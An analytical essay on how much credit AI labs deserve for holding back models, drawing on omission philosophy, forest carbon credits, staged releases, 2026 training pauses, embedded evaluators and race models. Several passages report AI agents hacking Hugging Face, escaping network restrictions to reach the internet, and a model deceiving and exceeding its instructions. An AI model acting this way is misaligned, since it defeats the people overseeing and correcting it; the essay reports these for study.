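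## Why not doing something earns little credit

Abstention means not training, publishing or releasing something one could have. It usually earns far less credit than it seems to deserve. If bringing powerful AI forward by a week does harm, someone who could have done so but held back has prevented that harm, and seems to deserve as much credit as someone who went ahead would deserve blame. People who argued about ChatGPT knew it had been released. If OpenAI had decided in November 2022 never to release it, few outsiders would have known about the decision, and nobody would have spent months estimating how many weeks it had delayed powerful AI.

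### Everyone else held back too

Even when people know about an abstention, it can be hard to say what distinguishes it from everyone else's. Philosophers call this the problem of profligate omissions. Bernstein's *Two Problems for Proportionality about Omissions* describes a gardener who promises to water your plant while you are away and doesn't, so the plant dies. It would have lived if he had watered it, so his failure seems to be a cause of its death. But it would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so by the same test her failure was a cause too, and so was everybody else's.

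Peter Menzies raised this in 2004 as an objection to David Lewis, who held, roughly, that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation* (Baltimore, 2011) reports that Lewis accepted that all these failures are causes but thought most of them were not worth mentioning.

Good outcomes have just as many omissions among their causes as bad ones do. Beebee remarks in *Causing and Nothingness* (2004) that, by this test, her not shooting someone called Maite helped cause Maite to drink a cup of coffee in Mexico City. Nobody would give her credit for that, or give credit to each of the about eight billion people who did not release a dangerous AI model yesterday.

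Beebee thinks common sense treats an omission as a cause when it is unusual or breaks a norm. If Flora always waters her neighbor's orchids and then stops, people blame her and not the other neighbors. If a park ranger fails to inspect an old tree and it falls on some rare flowers, people blame her even if it was her first day, because inspecting trees is her job. Beebee doesn't believe real causes can depend on human rules, so she concludes that omissions never cause anything, though they can help explain what happened. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* rejects the main arguments for views like hers. People who assign credit and blame can leave that dispute open, because they are applying norms either way.

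These norms are much more useful for identifying omissions that deserve blame than omissions that deserve credit, because people rarely get credit for doing what everyone expects. People may notice if a lab holds back a model while its competitors release similar ones, but the lab would get little credit if the law required every lab to hold such models back, even if its restraint did just as much good.

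Beebee also considers counting an omission as a cause only when the missing act came reasonably close to happening. She objects that a thoroughly neglectful dog owner, who would never have gone to the vet, would then have no part in causing his dog's blindness. This is a good objection for blame, but for credit the rule seems about right, since someone who was never tempted to shoot Maite deserves no praise for sparing her. Her other objection is that nobody can say how close is close enough. This applies to AI labs too, because crediting a lab for holding back requires judging how close it came to going ahead.

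### One decision, five baselines

That judgment is part of choosing a baseline, the assumed course of events against which one measures an action or an abstention. Suppose a lab discovers a training method that would bring powerful AI forward by eight weeks if it were public. The lab keeps the method secret and says it did so for safety. Let p be the probability that it would have published the method if it had not been worried about safety, and let q be the probability that nobody else would have published it. If the two are independent, the lab has prevented an expected

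8 × p × q weeks of acceleration.

At the invented rate used earlier, where each week adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, a week is worth 80,000 lives.

| What would have happened without the worry about safety | p | q | Weeks prevented | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab would have published, and nobody else would have | 1 | 1 | 8 | 640,000 |
| The lab would have published, but there was a 75% chance that a rival would too | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 160,000 |
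| The same, but there was an even chance that the lab would have kept the method to itself for commercial reasons | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 80,000 |
| The lab would have published, and a rival certainly would have too | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The lab would have kept the method to itself anyway | 0 | any | 0 | 0 |

The lab does exactly the same thing in every row, and outsiders can't tell the rows apart.

An abstention has additionality if it would not have happened without the reason someone claims credit for. Companies often have other reasons to hold back. Keeping a method secret gives them an advantage over competitors, and delaying a release gives engineers time to fix bugs. A company may also be unable to act, for example because it doesn't have enough chips to offer a new model to its customers. It can describe any of these cases as caution.

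Additionality depends on which reason for holding back one considers. A lab with strong scruples may deserve full moral credit for not publishing, because it would have published without those scruples. But a funder who pays that lab not to publish gets nothing for the money, since the lab would have held back anyway. The funder gets the most from paying a lab with no scruples.

A rival can also publish the method that the first lab withheld. If it does so three weeks later, the first lab has delayed publication by only three weeks.

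Claiming credit for withholding a method can undo the benefit. The lab has to tell people what it withheld, and once rivals know the method exists, they know they could find it too. If the announcement gives them a 50% chance of finding a method they would otherwise have missed, the eight weeks in the first row fall to four. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report reflect the same problem, since evidence that lets outsiders check a claim can also help rivals. A lab that holds back a finished model can claim credit more easily, since it can announce the delay without explaining how the model works.

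### Why payment rewards threats

Suppose a funder offers the lab $10 million for each week of acceleration it prevents, and no rival is close to finding the method. If the funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the lab will publish unless it is paid, holding back is worth $8 million. If the lab can persuade the funder that the chance is 90%, the payment rises to $72 million. The lab has earned an extra $64 million by seeming more reckless, and the pace of AI hasn't changed. The lab may even speed AI up if it has to do some of the dangerous work to make its threat believable.

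The economist Bård Harstad modeled this problem in *The market for conservation and other hostages* (2016), using the example of a forest. In his model, the owner is tempted to cut the forest down, while a buyer would gain more from keeping it standing. The owner prefers to keep the forest if the buyer is likely to pay for it, but the buyer does not want to pay while the owner is keeping it anyway. If the buyer never pays, the owner starts cutting. The owner therefore cuts some of the time, even though a sale would have made both better off. In an earlier presentation, Harstad (2011) called the forest a hostage and said that conservation is less likely when it is more valuable.

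Renting the forest is inefficient for similar reasons. Harstad finds that it works better than buying only when the owner would gain a lot from cutting and the buyer would find it expensive to protect the forest. Paying a lab to pause would resemble renting, because the lab could make the same threat when the pause ended.

Something like this has happened with industrial gases. Factories that make a common refrigerant, HCFC-22, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under United Nations climate agreements, some factories could earn carbon credits by destroying the waste gas. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants in developing countries produced significantly less of it in periods when they could not claim credits. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6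 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) studied Russian plants. Their waste gas increased dramatically after crediting began in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. The article explains that the credits could be worth more than it cost to destroy the gas. A scheme that paid labs for every dangerous model they built and didn't release would likewise give them a reason to build more.

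### Paying for forests that nobody cut down

Carbon markets provide the best evidence on what happens when people sell credits for not doing something. REDD+ projects protect tropical forests and sell credits for the carbon dioxide that deforestation would have released. Each project predicts how much forest its area would lose without protection, then earns credits for the difference between this baseline and the actual loss.

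In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) checked the baselines of 27 projects in six countries. For each site they built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of unprotected areas that together had lost forest at about the same rate as the site before the project began. The mixture's forest loss after that point is an estimate of what the site would have lost without the project.

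Of the 26 sites with a good enough match, only six showed evidence of less deforestation than their controls. West and colleagues could also compare the results for 18 projects with those projects' own forecasts, which implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. They estimated that only 5.5 million of these, or 6.2%, represented real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits to offset their own emissions.

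*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) argues that West and colleagues used wrong figures for the carbon saved per hectare and counted the credits projects expected to issue instead of those they issued. Correcting both errors would raise the share of real credits by 62%, but only to about 10%.

Others in the industry said that outside researchers miss local threats, such as disputes over who owns the land. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues tested this in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (2026). The 23 projects they studied had together claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as they could find. The most influential factor the researchers measured was travel time to the forest from the nearest town. Even if they had missed an equally influential factor, 13 of the 23 projects would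 still have claimed too much, and six would have if the missed factor were three times as influential.

In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects and judged the projects themselves more favorably. By the average estimate, 36 of the 44 reduced deforestation, although only 12 did so by a statistically significant amount. The typical project claimed about four times the reduction it had achieved. For all the credits combined, the figure was 10.7 times (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5), because a few of the largest sellers exaggerated the most.

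Swinfield and colleagues trace the excess to two choices the projects made. The projects picked the areas used to predict deforestation, and these were usually easier to reach than the protected forest. One project in Peru was on average more than 25 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, while its adjacent comparison area was less than 14 hours away. Projects could also choose among several approved forecasting methods. Some of the error may have been honest, since deforestation is hard to predict, but the sellers and the bodies that certified them both earned more when the forecast showed more deforestation.

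Abstention is easier to measure in forests than in AI. Satellites photograph forests, and researchers can choose a control from thousands of similar places. There are only a few leading AI labs, their plans are secret, and they react to one another. Suppose a lab holds a model back for six weeks and a rival responds by releasing its own three weeks early. Comparing the two labs would suggest a delay of nine weeks, although the field has lost less than six. Forest researchers have the same problem when loggers move next door, but most of their comparison areas are far away. If forest projects could overstate their abstention by a factor of four, AI labs could probably overstate theirs by more.

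### Votes for disaster relief and for preparation

Politicians who prevent disasters have a similar problem. They do act, for example by building a flood wall, but the benefit is damage that doesn't happen. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. The president's party gained about one vote for every $27,000 of disaster relief. They detected no gain in votes from spending on preparation.

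Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparation nevertheless prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. The government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparation, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

One possible explanation is that voters can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations. Another is that they just like receiving money, which AI restraint wouldn't give them. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, for instance as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and not when it served whole communities, for instance by clearing debris.

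Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, suspect that voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. They asked 2,932 Americans about an imaginary governor who had either raised disaster spending, paying for it with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, or declined to. Raising spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. People often claim in surveys to be more farsighted than they are, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters approved 82% of 11 state referendums on disaster preparation, compared with 75% of referendums of the same kind in general. The sample is small, and the politicians who proposed these referendums may have waited for a good moment. Still, people seem to reward prevention when someone tells them plainly what it is and what it costs.

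This is mildly encouraging for AI labs that delay finished models, because they can describe the delay in public, but less so for researchers who keep a discovery to themselves.

### What has helped, and whether it would help with AI

Fixing a baseline in advance stops the seller from adjusting it later, but this did little for forests while the projects chose their own baselines. They often kept the same baseline for ten years, even as the threats to the forest changed. In November 2023 Verra, the largest certifier, published a method under which it manages how baselines are set, according to Third World Network's *Study suggests that carbon offset projects not as beneficial as claimed* (2024). Newer rules use a region's average deforestation over the previous five or six years, and independent specialists calculate it.

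Swinfield and colleagues consider this a large improvement, but they warn that a historical average can still be badly wrong. Regional governments may also sign up when they expect deforestation to fall, or allow more deforestation beforehand to raise their baseline.

An outside body could set baselines for AI in the same way, using the average time between a lab's past releases. If it did so before anyone offered a reward, labs would have less to gain from threats. But such a baseline would go out of date much faster than one for a forest. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 as it had before, so an average over the previous five years would have been nearly useless.

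Independent measurement carries over better. An evaluator working inside a lab could record which models exist and whether they are ready for release before the lab decides what to do with them. That record would show whether the lab had something to withhold, and the evaluator could confirm this without revealing details to rivals. The evaluator would find it harder to tell why the lab held back, and couldn't see what rivals were about to do.

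Swinfield and colleagues would go further and issue credits only after comparing each forest with similar ones over the same period. The equivalent for a secret training method would be to wait until someone else publishes it. If the lab had left a sealed description with an auditor and a rival published the same method seven months later, the lab would have kept it out of general use for at most seven months. The delay could be shorter, because the rival might also have found the method earlier and kept quiet. Waiting makes it possible to measure the delay, but not how much the delay reduced the risk of extinction.

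Paying for a policy rather than for single acts also helps. When a program covers a whole region, loggers who move from one valley to the next don't reduce total logging, so nobody earns credits for driving them there. An agreement among all the leading AI labs would have the same advantage, because the total would include any work that one lab took over from another. But there would be no similar group of labs outside the agreement to compare them with, and developers in countries that hadn't joined could still do the work the labs gave up.

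A single lab can have a policy too, such as delaying any model that fails a certain safety test. If funders and the public gave the lab credit for keeping to the rule, whether or not it ever built a model that failed, it would gain nothing by building one or threatening to. This seems to me the most useful lesson for AI, but a lab gives up nothing while its rule doesn't apply, and it can drop the rule before it does, as Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause. So a lab should get only a little credit for adopting a rule, and most of it for the times it gave up a lot to follow the rule.

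## What happened when AI developers held back

AI developers have held back mainly by not releasing finished models or by slowing the training of new ones. A developer that withholds a model can prevent people from misusing it, and may put less pressure on rivals if they don't know how good the model is. But its own researchers can still use the model and start on the next one, so the race may go on as before. Slower training delays the development of more powerful models, at least at that company. The best-known cases before the summer of 2026 were withheld releases.

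### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an unusually fluent language model for its time, but published only a much smaller version, without the training data or training code. It was trying to prevent misuse, not to slow down AI. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam.

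OpenAI called its decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It admitted some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped few would do so at first and that people would have time to discuss the dangers. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Releasing the model in stages provided some evidence about the risk. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10, the full model scored 6.91 and the August version 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

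Hugging Face and a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also adopted staged releases. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. But two graduate students at Brown University published one later that month, and NVIDIA had already trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. So OpenAI's example made some developers more careful about releasing models, but it didn't stop developers from building bigger ones. By November, others had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2.

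Opinions differed on how much credit OpenAI deserved. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment", though OpenAI was a member of his organization. Other researchers said the replications had made it pointless. The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. *OpenAI* asked the company to release the model, while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered misuse before releasing their models.

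OpenAI probably lost little money by delaying the release of the full GPT-2, since it was not yet selling access to its language models, and the delay drew a lot of press coverage. The delay also did not slow the company's own work. In April 2019, while the full model was still unavailable to the public, OpenAI gave the demonstration that helped it win a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, and GPT-3 followed a year later.

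### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, using it for safety research in the meantime. The company said that it waited because it did not want to speed up AI development, and that it released Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to release the first hugely popular chatbot, and probably a great deal of investment.

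In a case study on language model releases in a CSET report, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner praised Anthropic for waiting to release its model until a competitor had a similar product on the market. They contrasted this with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked at other companies. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Altman had complained to her that the paper criticized OpenAI and praised a rival while federal regulators were investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as academic work. The board dismissed Altman that month, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within days and Toner lost her seat. The paper was at most one cause of the break between Altman and Toner.

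Others doubted that withholding Claude had prevented much racing, because word of its abilities had reached OpenAI. One participant in an online discussion guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because somebody had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and found it impressive. Another replied that Anthropic could have put pressure on OpenAI and still shown restraint, since a public release would have sped up AI more than a rumor did. A third warned against praising a company just because it had avoided the worst option.

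How much credit Anthropic deserves depends on what we compare its actions with. Suppose it could have released Claude in mid-August 2022, 15 weeks before ChatGPT, and that this would have started the same boom. ChatGPT came out about as long before GPT-4, so if Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT also applies to Claude, withholding Claude prevented one to four weeks of acceleration. Anthropic would then deserve credit compared with a company that released Claude immediately. But suppose there was also a 30% chance that, without the rumors about Claude, the boom would not have started until GPT-4. Building Claude then caused an expected 0.3 to 1.2 weeks of acceleration, so Anthropic would deserve some blame compared with a company that never built it.

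### Later delays and a model for selected partners

In July 2025, OpenAI also postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that the launch was a week away when Altman announced that the company needed more time for safety tests. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model from the computers of people who have downloaded it, so any problem it misses before release is permanent. The model came out on August 5, about three weeks late.

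In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model from the public more openly. It announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview generally, and published a 244-page system card describing the model's abilities and risks. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its most capable model so far and thought the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected technology companies access so they could strengthen their defenses before less responsible developers had similar models.

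Since Anthropic expected others to catch up, the benefit of holding back depends on how much time the defenders gained. Four months later, OpenAI concluded that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy, and it released the model in September. The two companies used different tests, so the models may not have been equally dangerous, but the defenders probably had months rather than years. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the program, at least for a while. Competitors also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible.

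### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. On August 7 it decided that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

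These steps slowed training itself, unlike the delays of GPT-2 and Claude. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify them.

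It did estimate how much computing power monitoring takes, and this permanent safeguard may slow the company down more than the two-week pause. Checking what the models were doing added about 20% to the computing power used for the monitored work. With a fixed supply of chips, a lab would have to do about 17% less of that work, which over a year is equivalent to stopping it for almost nine weeks. The real delay is probably smaller, because OpenAI can buy more chips and the extra computing power needed varies a lot between tasks.

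OpenAI's policy already required it to pause development if its models reached the "critical" level, until it had better controls. In July, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face hack seemed to show that the models had already reached that level. Anyone who judges companies by their conduct could therefore say that OpenAI was only keeping its promise, perhaps late. But companies under pressure sometimes break such promises, and if OpenAI would otherwise have done so, the pause still made a difference.

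OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not follow it in holding back. Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. OpenAI was soon releasing models quickly again. In September it launched GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

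On September 20 an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. The pause ended on October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

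During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back with them. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so cancelling it meant giving up a commercially valuable product. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so its customers may not have waited much longer than planned for a better model.

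Scientists generally approved of the cancellation, but they disagreed about how much praise it deserved. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford called it "great news" and saw real momentum for a slowdown, but said such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield thought slowing down wasn't the point, said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

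Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's in London found it peculiar that people were debating the matter, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. By that standard, OpenAI did only what anyone should expect. Baronchelli wanted companies to slow deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks. OpenAI went further by pausing training twice.

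### Keeping models inside the company

By November 2026, the debate had shifted to whether companies should ever release some of their models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. An intermediate proposal was to keep the most advanced models for internal use and give outsiders only limited access through products for fields such as science and mathematics.

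An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." For example, OpenAI agents running on unreleased models had already carried out the Hugging Face hack. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, lists other ways an internal model could do harm, such as running on its developer's computers without authorization or sabotaging the training of its successor.

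Keeping a model internal may not slow down progress either. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a company's own researchers are among the people who can do the most with a stronger model. A company that keeps its best model to itself may lose revenue that would have paid for further training, but it may also gain an advantage that its rivals can't see or copy. An internal-only policy could therefore reduce misuse by the public without slowing the race, while making the race much harder to observe.

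Anthropic also told Mills that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. This was presumably the postponement of at least six weeks. OpenAI said only that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Some people gave neither company credit. 第一财经's *模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news outlet, notes that some members of the public regard warnings that a model is too powerful to release as boastful marketing. A company can impress investors by describing its unreleased models this way, so its own account is weak evidence that it has held anything back for safety.

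### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have trouble checking even a simple claim that a company has paused training. The company could move the chips to another project, restart early, or cancel a model it had already decided not to sell. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Such tests can't reveal anything about a model the company never intends to release.

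Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems. With enough access, they could inspect training records to see whether a run had stopped, check what the chips were doing instead, and test the withheld model. They could also read what managers wrote when making the decision, which would help show whether safety was the real reason. Amodei called such evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

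Anthropic was the first of the two companies to begin, in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace, and access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

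METR's first report from this work suggests how these rules will operate. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed. It also listed important evidence it could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it showed.

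Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to decline an audit. Comparing METR to a bank supervisor also overstates its authority, because a supervisor has legal powers over a bank and METR has none over Anthropic. METR can still embarrass Anthropic by reporting that it broke a promise, and Anthropic would also be embarrassed if it withdrew METR's access.

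OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom, since each group has a defined task. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their work as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring. METR, for instance, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and a team of six from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. None of the four is specifically assigned to check whether OpenAI has kept to a pause, although METR might notice if a run continued when it shouldn't have.

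The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI would make it difficult to confirm that OpenAI had held back a model. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will have six weeks of access to a few models, including at least one that is only for internal use, but Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. If OpenAI shelved another model like GPT-6.1 Astra, Transluce could not publish results showing whether the decision was justified. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

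It would be even harder to establish why OpenAI had held a model back. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. An evaluator might therefore learn from an employee that a chip shortage had delayed a model, but be unable to report it.

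OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the program fell short of the promise, but was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners even though nobody was forcing it to.

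Regular public measurements could supplement the evaluators. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published some of the company's internal perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. On OpenAI's scale GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began to show breakthrough abilities in hacking and mathematics once they fell below 0.8. Pachocki proposed using perplexity to track progress and help the industry set safety standards. If a company published its scores regularly and an embedded evaluator confirmed them, outsiders could see whether its base models had stopped improving. But perplexity mostly reflects the first stage of training, so a company could hold its score steady and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

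## Whether one developer's speed or restraint changes the race

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 did not lead Anthropic to pause, but a single case is weak evidence about how rivals usually react. Researchers have also studied the question with models in which each developer does what is best for itself, given what the others do. In one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its skill minus the precautions it takes, both measured from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of precautions is the probability that its AI is safe. If each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If every team instead knows every team's skill, the leader takes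 only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a leader ahead by 0.8 takes a 20% risk and one ahead by 0.3 takes a 70% risk. In this model, more rivals and closer rivals therefore lead to less caution, although more rivals can reduce the danger in some cases where each team knows only its own skill.

### A prize and a shared danger

That model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't show how much sooner a race makes AI arrive. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates this for the "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power, x, to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A lab with a larger x finishes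 sooner.

The danger has two sources. Using a model of a given capability adds risk every month, and training a stronger model adds risk with every step forward, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. The hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

where F is capability, S is the stock of safety knowledge, and h and k set the size of the two dangers. Going slower means spending more months exposed to risk but knowing more about safety at each stage, so delay helps only if the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

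A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. If there is none, each lab has a business worth B and one lab also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. A lab's chance of winning, p, is higher the earlier it finishes, and each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ. A lab that takes T months therefore chooses x to maximize

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where H is now the hazard from all the labs together and r is the monthly rate at which labs discount later income.

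Let V be the amount by which a month's delay reduces the cumulative hazard when every lab delays. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, the labs would keep adding months of delay as long as V was at least r, because the only disadvantage of waiting together is that the income comes later.

A lab deciding alone does a different calculation. With N labs, each is the source of 1/N of the hazard, so if one lab delays by a month, the hazard falls by V/N. All N labs benefit, but the lab that delays counts only its own benefit. It also loses some of its chance at the prize. It accepts the delay only if

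V ≥ r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The term (N − 1)r is the hazard externality, which arises because each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. The last term is the contest, which arises because a lab that finishes earlier takes part of its rivals' chance at the prize.

Gan assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half the industry's value. Gan also sets κ at 0.075, which means a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 2.5. The three terms are then 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5%. If a month's delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.05, or 5%, it would easily be justified under a common rule, because the benefit is twenty times the loss from waiting, but a racing lab would refuse it.

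### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Here are the results for three labs. The second row gives the length of the takeoff period, calculated by applying Gan's formula to the research share.

| What governs the labs' speed | Computing power spent on capabilities | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab races | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab races for the prize but counts the harm to its rivals | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
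| Each lab decides alone, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest and the hazard externality reinforce each other, so their shares of the extra risk depend on which one we remove first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes 39%. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, attributes 65% of the gap to the contest and 35% to the externality.

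Publishing every discovery immediately would remove both causes in this model. No lab could get ahead, because all would work from the same knowledge. Each lab's research would also speed up every lab equally, so none could gain time for itself while leaving part of the danger to others. Labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. Gan points out that real publication falls short of this, because releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model covers only the danger of losing control of AI, not the danger of criminals or terrorists using the published methods.

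The common rule maximizes the value of the labs' businesses, so it isn't the best rule for humanity. It leaves a 6% chance of catastrophe because waiting longer would cost the labs more than they would gain. A rule that also took everyone else's lives into account would presumably have the labs move even more slowly.

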